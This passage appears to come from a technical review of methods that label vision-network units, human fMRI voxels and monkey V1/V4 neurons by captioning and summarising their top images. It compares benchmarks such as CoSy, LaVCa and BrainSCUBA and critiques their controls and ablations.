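| Correlation | 99% | 100% |

CoSy's two measures therefore penalise labels that are too general but often accept ones that are too narrow. In the comparison on units with known functions, correlation scored 0.88 and AUC scored 0.76.

The weakness comes with using generated images. For the label "dog", the benchmark counts its fifty generated pictures as dogs and every control photograph as something else, even though many of the photographs show dogs. A measure sensitive to these missing labels would give unreliable scores. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore consider AUC and MAD sensible choices for this kind of test, as long as researchers don't rely on them alone.

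Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure passes every check and give this as a reason for adding the correlation test. They also report that a unit's AUC and MAD are weak predictors of its correlation.

Describe-and-Dissect may do badly on AUC and well on correlation because the two measures can favor different labels. Suppose a unit responds to many kinds of perching bird. Every picture generated for "hummingbird" might activate it, while "perched creatures" would also produce a squirrel or a cat on a fence, so the narrow label would score higher on AUC. Over a whole dataset, the broad label could still have the higher correlation because it covers the other birds. Bai and colleagues' instruction to cover most of the captions encourages broad labels, whereas LINE keeps whichever concept produces the strongest activation.

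### What LINE and CoSy share

Both LINE and CoSy use Stable Diffusion XL, so LINE might have picked labels that suit the images this model generates. Zaigrajew and colleagues checked for this by running LINE with another image generator, FLUX.1, and leaving the benchmark unchanged.

| Version of LINE | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.93 | 3.41 | 0.046 |
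| Stable Diffusion XL, starting concepts only | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |

Using the same generator raises LINE's AUC by about 0.02. With FLUX.1, LINE still scores well above CLIP-Dissect's 0.84, so the shared generator accounts for little of its lead.

Changing the generator for this check leaves a larger overlap in place, because LINE and CoSy also share a criterion. For a given unit, the control photographs are the same whatever the label, so mean(A₀) and s(A₀) in the formula for MAD are constants. The label with the highest mean activation on generated pictures therefore also has the highest MAD. LINE searches for this label, although it uses only five pictures per concept and slightly different prompts.

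Both methods test candidate labels on generated pictures. Describe-and-Dissect chooses among five candidates and also considers their similarity to the exemplars, while LINE starts with ten concepts, adds up to eleven more and chooses by activation alone. LINE should therefore do better on this benchmark even if its labels are no better in other respects.

The last row of the table shows that the search adds little outside CoSy. The version in that row takes the best of the ten starting concepts and doesn't use Llama. Adding the ten rounds and the summary raises the average AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 but the correlation only from 0.045 to 0.047, and on three of the six networks the correlation was higher without the search. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this to LINE's scoring, which they designed to agree with CoSy's measures, and suggest that future versions might do better by targeting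 the measures that Oikarinen and colleagues recommend.

### Are the crops to blame?

Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute the low AUC of Describe-and-Dissect to cropping. They think many crops are hard to interpret, so the captioner describes them misleadingly and the final label becomes too broad, as with "various perched creatures". They question whether cropping is worth doing even in early layers.

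LINE did not test Describe-and-Dissect without crops, so the experiment can't separate the effect of cropping from that of BLIP, GPT or the ranking step. A broad label could equally result from the instruction to GPT to cover most of the captions in no more than five words. The correlation results also count against a general failure of cropping, because on the Places365 networks the same crops led to the labels with the highest correlations of any method.

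The comparison with FALCON, which also scores badly on CoSy, is not much stronger, because FALCON uses only crops and takes its wording from a large collection of existing captions, whereas Describe-and-Dissect also keeps the whole images.

Kopf and colleagues also had to change FALCON for their main comparison by turning off its filters, which accept only units with enough strongly activating images and a close match to a caption. Only 27 units across three layers of ResNet-18 passed, and the comparison sampled fifty units per layer. Without the filters, FALCON's AUC was about 0.5. On the 27 units that passed, FALCON still did worse than CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, so turning off the filters doesn't explain its poor results. But FALCON differs from those methods in much more than its crops.

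The results for early layers count more against cropping, because units there respond to small regions of an image and crops should help them most. Describe-and-Dissect had a consistently lower AUC than the other methods across the tested layers, while LINE stayed above 0.8 in all of them. Crops therefore aren't enough to make the pipeline work well in early layers, though it might do even worse without them.

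Bai and colleagues gave only a few examples to support cropping, so neither side has measured its effect. Running Describe-and-Dissect on the same units with whole images only, crops only, and both would measure it, ideally with AUC and correlation scores. Removing the crops should raise the AUC if they make labels too broad, and lower the correlation if they help the captioner find the relevant part of a picture.

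### MILAN's scores on CoSy

Zaigrajew and colleagues did not include MILAN, but Kopf and colleagues had tested it when they introduced CoSy. They used fifty units in a late layer of each of six networks, four of which also appear in the LINE comparison. The table gives AUCs, with the later results for the same networks in the last two columns.

| Network and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | CLIP-Dissect, later test | INVERT, later test |
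|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 | – | – |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 | – | – |

The two methods that took part in both tests scored lower in the second, so MILAN's scores from the first test aren't directly comparable with those in the LINE table. CLIP-Dissect's scores fell by 0.03 to 0.08, and INVERT's by 0.08 to 0.10. One reason is probably the change in vocabulary. In the first test, Kopf and colleagues added the dataset's category names to CLIP-Dissect's word list, while in the second, Zaigrajew and colleagues returned to the default lists for both methods. The second test also used a larger sample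 of units.

Even so, MILAN is probably worse than Describe-and-Dissect on this benchmark. On the four shared networks, MILAN averaged 0.56 in the first test, and Describe-and-Dissect averaged 0.78 in the second, which included the bug on ViT-B/16. The gap of 0.22 is more than twice the largest change between the tests for CLIP-Dissect or INVERT, but its exact size means little.

A low AUC also doesn't show that MILAN's labels are wrong. Kopf and colleagues mention "white areas", "nothing" and "similar patterns" as labels that a text-to-image model struggles to draw. They argue that this is partly a flaw in the labels, since an explanation should be easy to understand. That criticism applies to "nothing", but a person can easily understand "white areas". Even if that label correctly describes a unit that responds to white patches in otherwise ordinary photographs, Stable Diffusion XL may draw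 something that doesn't activate the unit.

CoSy is therefore a poor test of the abstract labels on which a trained decoder might do better than captions. The earlier SigLIP test doesn't require generating images from the labels, and MILAN scored lower than Describe-and-Dissect there too. The ResNet-50 part of that test is better evidence than the CoSy scores because both methods labelled units from the same layer under the same conditions.

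## Captioning and summarizing for human brain voxels: LaVCa

Functional MRI divides the brain into voxels and records how strongly each one responds while a person looks at pictures. Each voxel pools the activity of many neurons. An encoding model predicts a voxel's response from an image, so a program can treat the voxel as a unit and search for its exemplars among images the person has never seen.

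*LaVCa* (Matsuyama, Nishimoto and Takagi, 2025) labelled voxels in the visual cortex of four people by captioning each voxel's exemplar images and summarizing the captions. For the Natural Scenes Dataset, each person had viewed about 10,000 photographs three times. The photographs come from COCO, where every image has captions written by people. LaVCa's ablations are useful for judging the summarizer because they cover 5,000 voxels per person and score the labels against recorded brain responses.

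### From a voxel's response to a sentence

CLIP turns each photograph into a vector x of length 1. For each voxel, Matsuyama and colleagues used up to 9,000 photographs to fit a vector of weights w such that

predicted response = w · x.

The researchers kept another 1,000 photographs for testing. LaVCa then uses the encoding model to predict the voxel's response to about 1.7 million images from OpenImages, a public collection, and takes the fifty images with the highest predicted responses as exemplars. If the encoding model is wrong about a voxel, the exemplars for that voxel will be misleading.

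MiniCPM-V captions each exemplar briefly. GPT-4o then summarizes the fifty captions as five distinct concepts, called keywords, which can be words or short phrases. Its instruction follows VisDiff's and keeps the request for properties that "hold more often for the images in this group", although GPT-4o receives no second group. Asking for five concepts leaves room for separate meanings, whereas Describe-and-Dissect requests one shared theme.

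A filter then measures the CLIP similarity between each keyword and the voxel's weights, converts the similarities into shares that add up to 1, and drops the keywords with low shares. Because the shares are relative, a mediocre keyword can be kept if the others match worse.

The last stage, the Sentence Composer, is a component that Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2024) used in the image captioner *MeaCap*. It starts with the keywords in a row and repeatedly keeps, replaces or inserts words. Each candidate word gets the score

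0.2 log p + 0.2 c + 1.2 s,

where p is the word's probability in that position, c its average CLIP similarity to the exemplars' captions, and s its CLIP similarity to the voxel's weights. With natural logarithms and equal c, a word half as probable as its rival needs an s about 0.12 higher to win.

The resulting labels can be odd, such as "Car boot handbag baked in good polka dot patterned bicycle dessert" for one voxel. When a sentence puts everything in one scene, readers can't tell whether a voxel responds to bicycles and also to cakes, or to cakes decorated with bicycles.

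### Scoring labels against brain responses

In the main test, the sentence encoder Sentence-BERT measures how similar a voxel's label is to the COCO caption of each test photograph. These similarities serve as predictions of the voxel's responses, and the label's accuracy is their rank correlation with the measured responses. This is a form of the prediction test, but a label can score well only if it describes things that COCO captions mention, so a correct label about diagonal lines would probably score near zero.

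A second, image-level test generates a picture from the label with the text-to-image model FLUX.1 and uses the picture's CLIP similarity to each test photograph as the prediction.

Most accuracies below come from the sentence-level test and cover the 5,000 voxels per person with the highest training accuracy. LaVCa averages 0.264 across the four people. The encoding models average about 0.50 on their own best 5,000 voxels, so turning a voxel's weights into a sentence seems to lose roughly half of the correlation.

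Matsuyama and colleagues also tested LaVCa on BOLD5000, a smaller dataset from four other people. Accuracy averaged 0.137 for the best 500 voxels per person. The encoding models were weaker there as well, at 0.302, and the researchers attribute the drop to shorter scans and noisier data.

### Summaries and joined captions

Joining the exemplars' captions into one long label gives a baseline for how much the summary loses. The joined label became more accurate as captions were added, up to ten, but it also became much longer. LaVCa's labels reached a similar accuracy and stayed short as the number of exemplars grew.

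A summary is clearly better than a single caption of about the same length. LaVCa's label scored 0.264 on average, compared with 0.224 for the caption of the best exemplar. The label averaged 11.9 words and the caption 10.4, by a count that leaves out many common words. Five exemplars were enough for most of the gain. LaVCa scored 0.255 with five, 0.258 with ten, 0.264 with fifty and 0.262 with a hundred.

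The comparison with long labels is less secure. By default, this version of Sentence-BERT cuts off its input after 256 word pieces, and ten to fifteen captions could reach that limit. The joined captions may therefore have stopped improving because any further text was cut off. Comparing each caption separately with the test photographs and averaging the similarities would avoid the problem.

Both kinds of label also start from the same captions, so this test measures what the summarizer loses and not what MiniCPM-V leaves out.

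### One keyword or five

For subject 1, the full pipeline has an accuracy of 0.246, and a version that returns a single keyword has 0.205. Matsuyama and colleagues take this difference as evidence for combining several keywords in a sentence. The single-keyword version also lacks the Sentence Composer, but their ablations separate the two changes.

| Label | Subject 1 | Average of four people |
|---|---|---|
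| One keyword | 0.205 | 0.228 |
| One keyword, composed into a sentence | 0.237 | 0.253 |
| Five keywords | 0.230 | 0.252 |
| Five keywords, composed into a sentence | 0.246 | 0.264 |
| Ten keywords, composed into a sentence | 0.241 | 0.257 |

With the composer, using five keywords instead of one adds only 0.009 for subject 1 and 0.011 on average. Adding the composer to a single keyword gives a larger gain. The composer may be restoring content, because it favours words that resemble the exemplars' captions and the voxel's weights. A full sentence may also be closer in style to a COCO caption than a single keyword is.

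Five keywords did slightly better than one in all four people, with or without the composer. Ten did worse than five in all four, probably because the list began to include irrelevant concepts.

### Replacing the captioner, the summarizer and CLIP

The remaining ablations change one part of the full pipeline at a time. The table gives averages over the four people.

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
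| None | 0.264 |
| BLIP as captioner | 0.261 |
| Llama 3.1 70B as summarizer | 0.258 |
| A parser instead of a language model | 0.255 |
| FG-CLIP instead of CLIP in the encoding model | 0.262 |
| SigLIP 2 instead of CLIP in the encoding model | 0.252 |

Replacing MiniCPM-V with the older BLIP lowers the score by only 0.003. As in Describe-and-Dissect, later stages may hide differences between captioners, since five keywords can't hold much of the extra detail in MiniCPM-V's captions.

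Replacing GPT-4o with the parser is a more informative comparison, because the parser extracts concepts from the captions' wording, whereas GPT-4o can propose something no caption states. GPT-4o scored only 0.009 higher, although it was ahead in all four people. For most of these voxels, then, extracting concepts the captions already name may be nearly enough. The sentence-level test may also understate GPT-4o's contribution, because an inferred pattern is less likely to appear in a COCO caption.

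*BrainExplore* (Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2025) also uses a separate captioner and summarizer to label patterns of brain activity. The researchers found that models often gave wrong or overly general answers when asked what several images had in common. They give no figures for this, and the earlier comparison on driving images found little difference between using captions and using images with a newer model.

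LaVCa uses CLIP to provide features for the encoding model, which selects the exemplars, and also to filter the keywords and guide the composer. The filter favours keywords that agree with the weights that selected the images, even if those weights describe the voxel badly, so it is not an independent check on a label. Testing labels on new images, as Describe-and-Dissect does, would require new brain scans. No ablation removes the filter alone, so its effect is unknown.

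The accuracies are not circular, because the responses to the test photographs were measured in the scanner. The sentence-level test also uses a different encoder, and replacing that encoder with mpnet barely changed the scores. But if CLIP's embedding leaves out something the voxel responds to, the labels can't describe it, because no later stage can recover it.

Matsuyama and colleagues also ran a version without the encoding model. Its exemplars were the photographs with the strongest measured responses, and it used their COCO captions. Accuracy fell from 0.306 to 0.276 for subject 5 and from 0.218 to 0.094 for subject 7. They attribute the loss to noise in the recordings. Subject 7's responses were also the hardest for the encoding models to predict, which fits that explanation. But the exemplars in this version came from thousands of images instead of 1.7 million, and the filter and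 composer no longer used the voxel's weights, so noise may explain only part of the loss.

### BrainSCUBA

The main comparison is with BrainSCUBA, which produces a label without captioning any exemplars. Luo, Tarr and colleagues (2023) use the same kind of linear encoding model. Since every image vector has length 1, the predicted response is highest for a vector that points in the same direction as the voxel's weights. No real photograph has exactly that vector, so BrainSCUBA replaces it with a weighted average of the vectors of about two million images. Image k has the weight

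exp(w · x_k / τ) / Σ exp(w · x_j / τ),

with w scaled to length 1 and τ set to 1/150. An image whose similarity to the weights is 0.01 higher than another's therefore counts about 4.5 times as much. A captioner, ClipCap, then describes the averaged vector as if it came from one photograph.

Its labels match what neuroscientists already know about large regions. In the four people Luo and colleagues studied most closely, an average of 89 per cent of the labels in a face region mentioned people, compared with 5 per cent in a region that responds to places.

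The table compares BrainSCUBA with LaVCa on both tests.

| Test and method | Subject 1 | Subject 2 | Subject 5 | Subject 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence level, BrainSCUBA | 0.207 | 0.251 | 0.264 | 0.182 |
| Sentence level, LaVCa | 0.246 | 0.287 | 0.306 | 0.218 |
| Image level, BrainSCUBA | 0.188 | 0.226 | 0.250 | 0.169 |
| Image level, LaVCa | 0.213 | 0.250 | 0.273 | 0.187 |

LaVCa leads by about 17 per cent on the sentence-level test and 11 per cent on the image-level test. The image-level lead makes it unlikely that wording explains the whole advantage. The image-level test uses CLIP, but so do both methods.

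Matsuyama and colleagues wrote their own version of BrainSCUBA because the original code was not yet public. They used the 1.7 million OpenImages pictures for the averaging and fitted the weights by ridge regression, which predicted responses slightly better than the original's training method. The original makes a label from each of five image sets and keeps the one with the highest CLIP similarity to the voxel's weights. Matsuyama and colleagues don't mention this step in describing their version, and if they left it out, BrainSCUBA could have performed worse as a result.

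LaVCa's labels use an average of 16,922 different words per person, compared with 3,193 for BrainSCUBA's. Most of this difference comes from the captioner, since MiniCPM-V's captions of the best exemplars alone use 13,959 different words. Those captions predict brain responses about as accurately as BrainSCUBA's labels (0.224 versus 0.226), and accuracy improved only when LaVCa combined several captions.

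BrainSCUBA, like MILAN, decodes visual features directly, but it was not trained on human descriptions of units. It uses *ClipCap*, which Mokady, Hertz and Bermano (2021) trained on ordinary captions of single images. LaVCa's lead is therefore evidence for summarizing several captions over decoding one averaged vector, but we can infer little from it about decoders trained to describe units. The comparison also does not isolate the summary step, because ClipCap uses GPT-2, a much older language model than LaVCa's GPT-4o. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that BrainSCUBA's labels reflect the captioner's biases.

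BrainSCUBA's decoding is much faster than LaVCa's method. BrainSCUBA labels more than 20,000 voxels in under an hour on one consumer graphics card, while LaVCa takes about 15 seconds per voxel on a server, or about 83 hours for 20,000 voxels.

### Details that brief captions omit

LaVCa's labels are less accurate in face regions, with an average accuracy of 0.095 in the occipital face area (OFA) against 0.213 in the parahippocampal place area (PPA). Matsuyama and colleagues suggest that MiniCPM-V's brief captions mention a face or a person but omit the eyes and nose, so GPT-4o never receives those details. Describe-and-Dissect probably missed a unit's response to animal ears for the same reason.

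Longer captions might help. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) compared human captions with those from five vision-language models on the same brain dataset. Within each set, longer captions carried more visual information, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.88. BrainExplore already prompts its captioner for colours, activities and body postures. Matsuyama and colleagues did not vary the length of the individual captions, so it is unclear whether their summarizer would keep the extra detail.

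The summarizer can also drop a detail that was in the caption. For one OFA voxel, the best exemplar's caption mentions two bananas with faces drawn on them, and BrainSCUBA's label is "A banana with a smiley face drawn on it". LaVCa's label describes a fruit cake with banana icing and doesn't mention a face. Its accuracy is 0.060, compared with 0.089 for the caption and 0.106 for BrainSCUBA's label. This is a single example, but the face is the detail that a face region would be most likely to respond to.

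Shuffling labels among voxels in the same region shows how specific the labels are to individual voxels. In the OFA, shuffling lowers accuracy from 0.095 to 0.028, so the labels capture differences between voxels. In the PPA, accuracy falls only from 0.213 to 0.151. A label written for another voxel there keeps about 70 per cent of the accuracy, perhaps because any mention of a room or building helps to predict PPA responses.

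### Several properties in one voxel

Matsuyama and colleagues also measured how many kinds of thing each voxel's label covers. For each brain region, they sorted the nouns from all the labels into six clusters by CLIP similarity, then counted the clusters that each voxel's nouns fell into. In the extrastriate body area, which responds to bodies, about 85 per cent of voxels had nouns from at least three clusters, and 1 per cent had nouns from just one. They conclude that single voxels can encode several distinct concepts.

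The conclusion is plausible, but this count is weak evidence for it because GPT-4o is instructed to list five distinct concepts whatever the voxel responds to. Voxels in the body area average 3.59 clusters each, and five nouns assigned at random to six equally likely clusters would also cover 3.59 on average. The exact match is partly luck, since labels vary in their number of nouns and clusters vary in size, but the analysis still needs a control. Running it on final-layer network units with one known meaning would show how many clusters the instruction produces by itself.

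Testing each keyword separately would be more direct. If a label mentions bicycles and cakes, photographs of cakes without bicycles and photographs of bicycles without cakes should each raise the voxel's measured response.

Even a voxel that passed this test might contain no neuron that responds to both. Some of its neurons could respond to bicycles and others to cakes, and the scanner would record their combined activity. In a vision network, by contrast, a polysemantic channel itself responds to each thing.

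BrainExplore tries to separate such mixtures before labelling them. Wasserman and colleagues break down the activity of each brain region into patterns across its voxels, using sparse autoencoders and other methods. They then score how consistently each pattern's top images show each of about 1,300 concepts. On average over eight people, 86 concepts scored above 0.5 with single voxels, and 219 did with patterns from sparse autoencoders. Mixed responses in single voxels could explain this difference, but so could noise, which a pattern across many voxels can average out. The scores cover only the images that activate a pattern most, so they don't show how well a concept predicts the pattern's response to other images.

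## Captioning and summarizing for monkey visual neurons

An electrode in a monkey's visual cortex can record single neurons, unlike a brain scan. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) labelled such neurons by captioning and summarizing. Their captions were much longer than those in LaVCa or Describe-and-Dissect. They also described the images that activate each neuron least, and measured how closely the text at each stage matched the neurons' activity.

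### From recordings to exemplars

The neurons come from two areas of the macaque brain. V1 is the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see, and its neurons respond to edges and stripes with a particular orientation and width. V4 is a later stage of visual processing, and its neurons respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture. Neuroscientists already have compact formulas for V1 neurons, so these neurons serve as a check on the method. No such formulas exist for V4 neurons, so verbal descriptions might add to what is known about them.

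*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) describes the recordings. Monkeys viewed 7,500 to 15,000 different images per session, each for 120 milliseconds. The researchers then fitted networks that predict each neuron's response to any image. The V4 model takes its features from a ResNet-50 trained on image classification, and the V1 model takes its features from the first layer of another image classifier.

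Lad and colleagues kept only neurons whose predicted and recorded responses to test images correlated above 0.4. This left 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4, about half of those recorded there. The V4 results therefore apply to neurons that an image classifier's features can predict fairly well.

The pipeline then runs these model neurons on 1.2 million ImageNet images, in greyscale for V1 and in colour for V4. A neuron's exemplars are the fifteen images with the highest predicted response. For most neurons, the pipeline also uses the fifteen with the lowest.

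### Captions detailed enough to redraw the image

Gemini 3.0 Pro captions each image in one long paragraph, written "as if someone must recreate the image from your words alone". The instructions require exact shades, textures, lighting, proportions, orientations and positions, and forbid interpretation. Gemini then reads the fifteen captions and writes a paragraph, which Lad and colleagues call a semantic hypothesis, about what activates the neuron.

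| Stage | Describe-and-Dissect | Lad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Highest activation, whole or cropped | Fifteen highest and, for most neurons, fifteen lowest |
| Captions | Short, then shortened further | A detailed paragraph per image |
| Summary | Five candidate labels of one to five words | One paragraph for each end of the range |
| Generated images | Ten per candidate, used to choose the label | Fifteen per hypothesis, used only to test it |

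The summary instructions address several weaknesses of short labels. Gemini must describe visible features instead of naming a category, such as "a thin curved metallic edge" instead of "a tool". It must also state which properties can vary without affecting the response, and give the feature's typical size, position, colour and contrast with the background. For one V4 neuron, the resulting hypothesis describes a prominent, high-contrast feature resembling an eye.

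Lad and colleagues did not run the pipeline with short captions, so the contribution of the extra detail is unknown. They checked the captions by having a text-to-image model, Imagen 4.0, redraw the images from them. In the embedding space of the vision network DINOv3, the redrawn images were closer to the originals than to 100 random images. This test is easy to pass because a redrawn parrot will be closer to the original parrot than to a random car or building, even if the caption is only "a parrot on a branch". Comparing images redrawn from long and short captions would show what the extra detail preserves.

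For V1, the hypotheses mention oriented edges, stripe width, and whether a feature is lighter or darker than its background. Lad and colleagues regard this as a successful check, because nobody told Gemini what V1 neurons respond to. But the instructions ask about orientation and contrast, so these terms would probably appear in a hypothesis for almost any neuron. The better evidence is that the same instructions produced different descriptions for V4, with more combinations of form, colour and texture.

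### The images that activate a neuron least

Describe-and-Dissect uses only the highest-ranked images. For many visual neurons, the lowest-ranked images are informative too, because these neurons fire at a steady rate even when the monkey sees a blank screen. Some images raise the rate and others push it below that baseline. A description of the suppressing images differs from a polysemantic unit's second meaning, because those images lower the response rather than raising it.

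Neurons that are nearly silent for most images have no room to fall, so their lowest-ranked images are close to arbitrary. Lad and colleagues separate the two kinds by skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is. For a neuron's responses a with mean ā and standard deviation σ,

skewness = average of ((a − ā) / σ)³.

A neuron has high skewness if it responds strongly to a few images and hardly at all to the rest, and skewness near 0 if its responses vary evenly above and below their average. Lad and colleagues write suppressive hypotheses only for neurons with skewness below 2, which leaves 343 in V1 and 166 in V4. They acknowledge that the cutoff is a practical choice, because the neurons form a continuum.

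Karantzas and colleagues checked the distinction against recorded responses. For neurons below the cutoff, the test image with the lowest predicted response tended to push the recorded response below baseline. For neurons above the cutoff, recorded responses to the image with the lowest predicted response were spread over almost the whole range.

Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence from living animals in *A Tale of Two Tails*. They used models of V4 neurons to choose, from 500,000 photographs, ten images meant to strongly activate each neuron and ten meant to suppress it, then showed these to a monkey. For a typical neuron, the median response to the suppressing images was at the 5.5th percentile of its responses to random photographs, and the median response to the activating images was at the 98.5th. The suppressing images also reduced firing below its level during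 the blank screen that followed.

Artificial units differ from these neurons because many networks set every negative activation to zero, so any number of images can tie for the lowest activation. Gondur and colleagues found a median skewness of 2.06 for units in a middle layer of ResNet-50 and 4.43 in a late layer, compared with 0.87 for their V4 neurons. They also asked people to guess which of two images would activate a model neuron or a ResNet-50 unit more. Seeing both the most and least activating images helped most with V4 neurons, but for ResNet-50 units it helped about as much as seeing only the most activating ones.

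Even so, the lowest images can be useful in pipelines for artificial networks. When Gondur and colleagues trained a program to predict the ResNet-50 units, it did better with the top and lowest images together than with the top images alone. In their example of a unit that detects dogs, a program trained only on dog images may focus on small differences between breeds and never learn that the unit ignores cats and aeroplanes.

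A summarizer can make a similar mistake if it has no images for comparison. FALCON, introduced in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023), finds images that resemble the exemplars but barely activate the unit, and uses them to rule out words that would fit both.

Lad and colleagues' method seems to lack this benefit. Their methods section describes Gemini looking for features that distinguish the two sets of captions, but their diagram shows a separate summary for each set, and the printed instructions mention only one set. If Gemini never compares the sets, a feature common to both, such as a blurred background, could end up in both hypotheses.

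### Testing hypotheses with generated images

To test a hypothesis, Gemini turns it into fifteen varied image descriptions, and Imagen 4.0 draws one picture from each. A program then tries rotating each picture by any angle, shifting it by up to 1.5 per cent of its width or height, and enlarging or shrinking it by up to 10 per cent, and keeps the version with the most extreme predicted response. A neuron passes if the response to its best picture ranks close enough to the top or bottom of its responses to the 1.2 million photographs.

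The table gives the percentage of neurons that passed at three thresholds. The figures in brackets are for random photographs adjusted in the same way.

| Hypothesis | Most extreme 10% | Most extreme 5% | Most extreme 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, activating | 99.5 (33.2) | 96.1 (8.8) | 84.4 (0.0) |
| V1, activating | 98.4 (43.1) | 96.1 (8.1) | 80.6 (0.7) |
| V4, suppressing | 99.4 (45.2) | 97.6 (13.3) | 78.9 (0.0) |
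| V1, suppressing | 59.5 (43.8) | 56.6 (23.5) | 47.8 (4.0) |

The gap between hypotheses and random photographs is very large, but the comparison may be uneven because each hypothesis gets fifteen attempts and only the best counts. The best of fifteen independent random photographs would reach the top 5 per cent for about 54 per cent of neurons (1 − 0.95¹⁵), even without any rotation, so the 8 or 9 per cent reported for random photographs cannot come from the best of fifteen. Lad and colleagues do not state how many random photographs they used per neuron, or whether they averaged over them.

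The result at the stricter threshold is more convincing. Fifteen random photographs would reach the top 1 per cent for only about 14 per cent of neurons, compared with more than 80 per cent for the activating hypotheses. Rotating and scaling the photographs would raise the 14 per cent figure by an unknown amount, so a fair control could narrow the gap considerably.

A second control would swap hypotheses between neurons to test whether each hypothesis is specific to its neuron, much as LaVCa shuffled labels between voxels. Karantzas and colleagues found that one neuron's exemplars often strongly activate other neurons in the same area, so pictures generated from another neuron's hypothesis might pass far more often than random photographs do.

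The rotation makes the test less informative for V1. Lad and colleagues included it because hypotheses often don't specify a feature's position, size or angle, and because Imagen cannot match a neuron's preferred orientation. But if the program tries every angle, "vertical stripes" and "horizontal stripes" do equally well for a neuron that responds only to vertical ones. The test can confirm that a neuron responds to stripes of roughly a certain width, but not that the hypothesis gives the right orientation. Position and size matter more, since the program adjusts them only slightly.

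### The failures of suppression in V1

Suppressive hypotheses worked almost as well as activating ones in V4, but in V1 they failed for about 43 per cent of neurons at the 5 per cent threshold. For about 40 per cent of V1 neurons, none of the fifteen pictures reached the bottom 10 per cent. Fifteen random photographs would all miss it only about 21 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁵), so for some neurons the hypothesis was probably worse than choosing photographs at random. When a hypothesis did work, it usually worked well, since at least one picture reached the bottom 1 per cent for 47.8 per cent of neurons.

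Lad and colleagues offer two tentative explanations for why the suppressing hypotheses failed more often than the activating ones. The first is that an image can fail to match a V1 neuron's preferences in many ways, such as having the wrong orientation or stripe width, and a single paragraph may merge these into a description that fits none of them. The second is that words and image generators are too imprecise for such features. They add, however, that imprecision should make the activating hypotheses fail more often, because the range of activating images is narrower than the range of suppressing ones and so easier to miss.

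Karantzas and colleagues measured how similar the lowest-ranked images are to one another in an embedding space fitted to human judgments of similarity. In V1, these images were significantly more alike than random ones for 281 of 315 neurons, compared with 293 for the top-ranked images. For most neurons, the lowest-ranked images therefore share something that a description could capture. Another possibility is that Imagen's pictures tend to have clear outlines, which activate many V1 neurons whatever the hypothesis describes. Testing pictures generated from unrelated text would show whether this is the case.

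### Measuring the loss at each stage

Lad and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to estimate what the text loses. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) explain in *Representational geometry* that the method's main advantage is that it compares two representations of the same things without having to match up their individual parts. In this case, the analysis calculates how similar each pair of neurons is in one representation, such as the activity their exemplars evoke, and in another, such as the embeddings of the captions. It then correlates the two lists of similarities.

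Suppose neurons A and B both respond to eyes and neuron C responds to stripes. Their activity similarities are 0.9 for A and B, 0.1 for A and C, and 0.2 for B and C. If the corresponding caption similarities are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4, the correlation is almost 1, because the two eye neurons are again the most similar pair. If A's exemplars are mostly animals, B's are mostly dolls and C's are zebras, the caption similarities might instead be 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4. The correlation is then about −0.74, even if every caption mentions the eyes.

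The real comparison represents each neuron by the average over eight of its exemplars or by its hypothesis. The activity is the models' predicted response, since the monkeys never saw most of these images. DINOv3 provides the image embeddings, and the small language model Qwen3 0.6B provides the text embeddings.

| Compared with neural activity | V4 | V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplar images | 0.52 | 0.62 |
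| Captions | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Hypotheses | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Images generated from the hypotheses | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Predicted activity for those images | 0.49 | 0.25 |

All of these are well above chance. When Lad and colleagues shuffled the neurons 10,000 times, 95 per cent of the correlations fell below about 0.03.

In V4, captioning lowers the correlation from 0.52 to 0.36, and summarizing makes no difference. In V1, captioning lowers it by 0.11 and summarizing by a further 0.28. Plausibly, the V1 captions still contain some information about edges and textures, but it is spread over long descriptions of objects and is lost in the summary. V4 neurons respond to features that are easier to name, so they are easier to keep in a summary.

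The summaries may have lost relevant information in V4 even though the 0.36 did not change. The V4 captions and hypotheses have a correlation of only 0.36 with each other, so summarizing changed the pattern of similarities considerably. It may have removed irrelevant details about objects and some relevant details about texture, and the two effects may have cancelled out.

The lower rows of the table give another reason for caution. In both areas, images generated from the hypotheses agree with neural activity better than the hypotheses do. Lad and colleagues interpret this as recovering some of the information lost in the text. But Imagen draws only from text based on the hypothesis, so it can add general knowledge of how eyes or stripes look, but no facts about the neuron that the text left out. The hypotheses must therefore have already contained some of the information, and the text embeddings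 did not reflect it. This would not follow if the analysis used images that the program had already rotated to suit the neuron.

A correlation of this kind depends on what dominates each embedding. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows, using networks trained on known tasks, that similarity analysis can mislead if some features shape a representation more than others. Qwen's embedding of a long caption may likewise mostly reflect the objects in it and barely change with a phrase about a diagonal edge. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows mathematically that, for simple linear networks, similarity analysis reliably tracks whether two networks compute the same function only when other constraints force each function to have a unique pattern of similarities.

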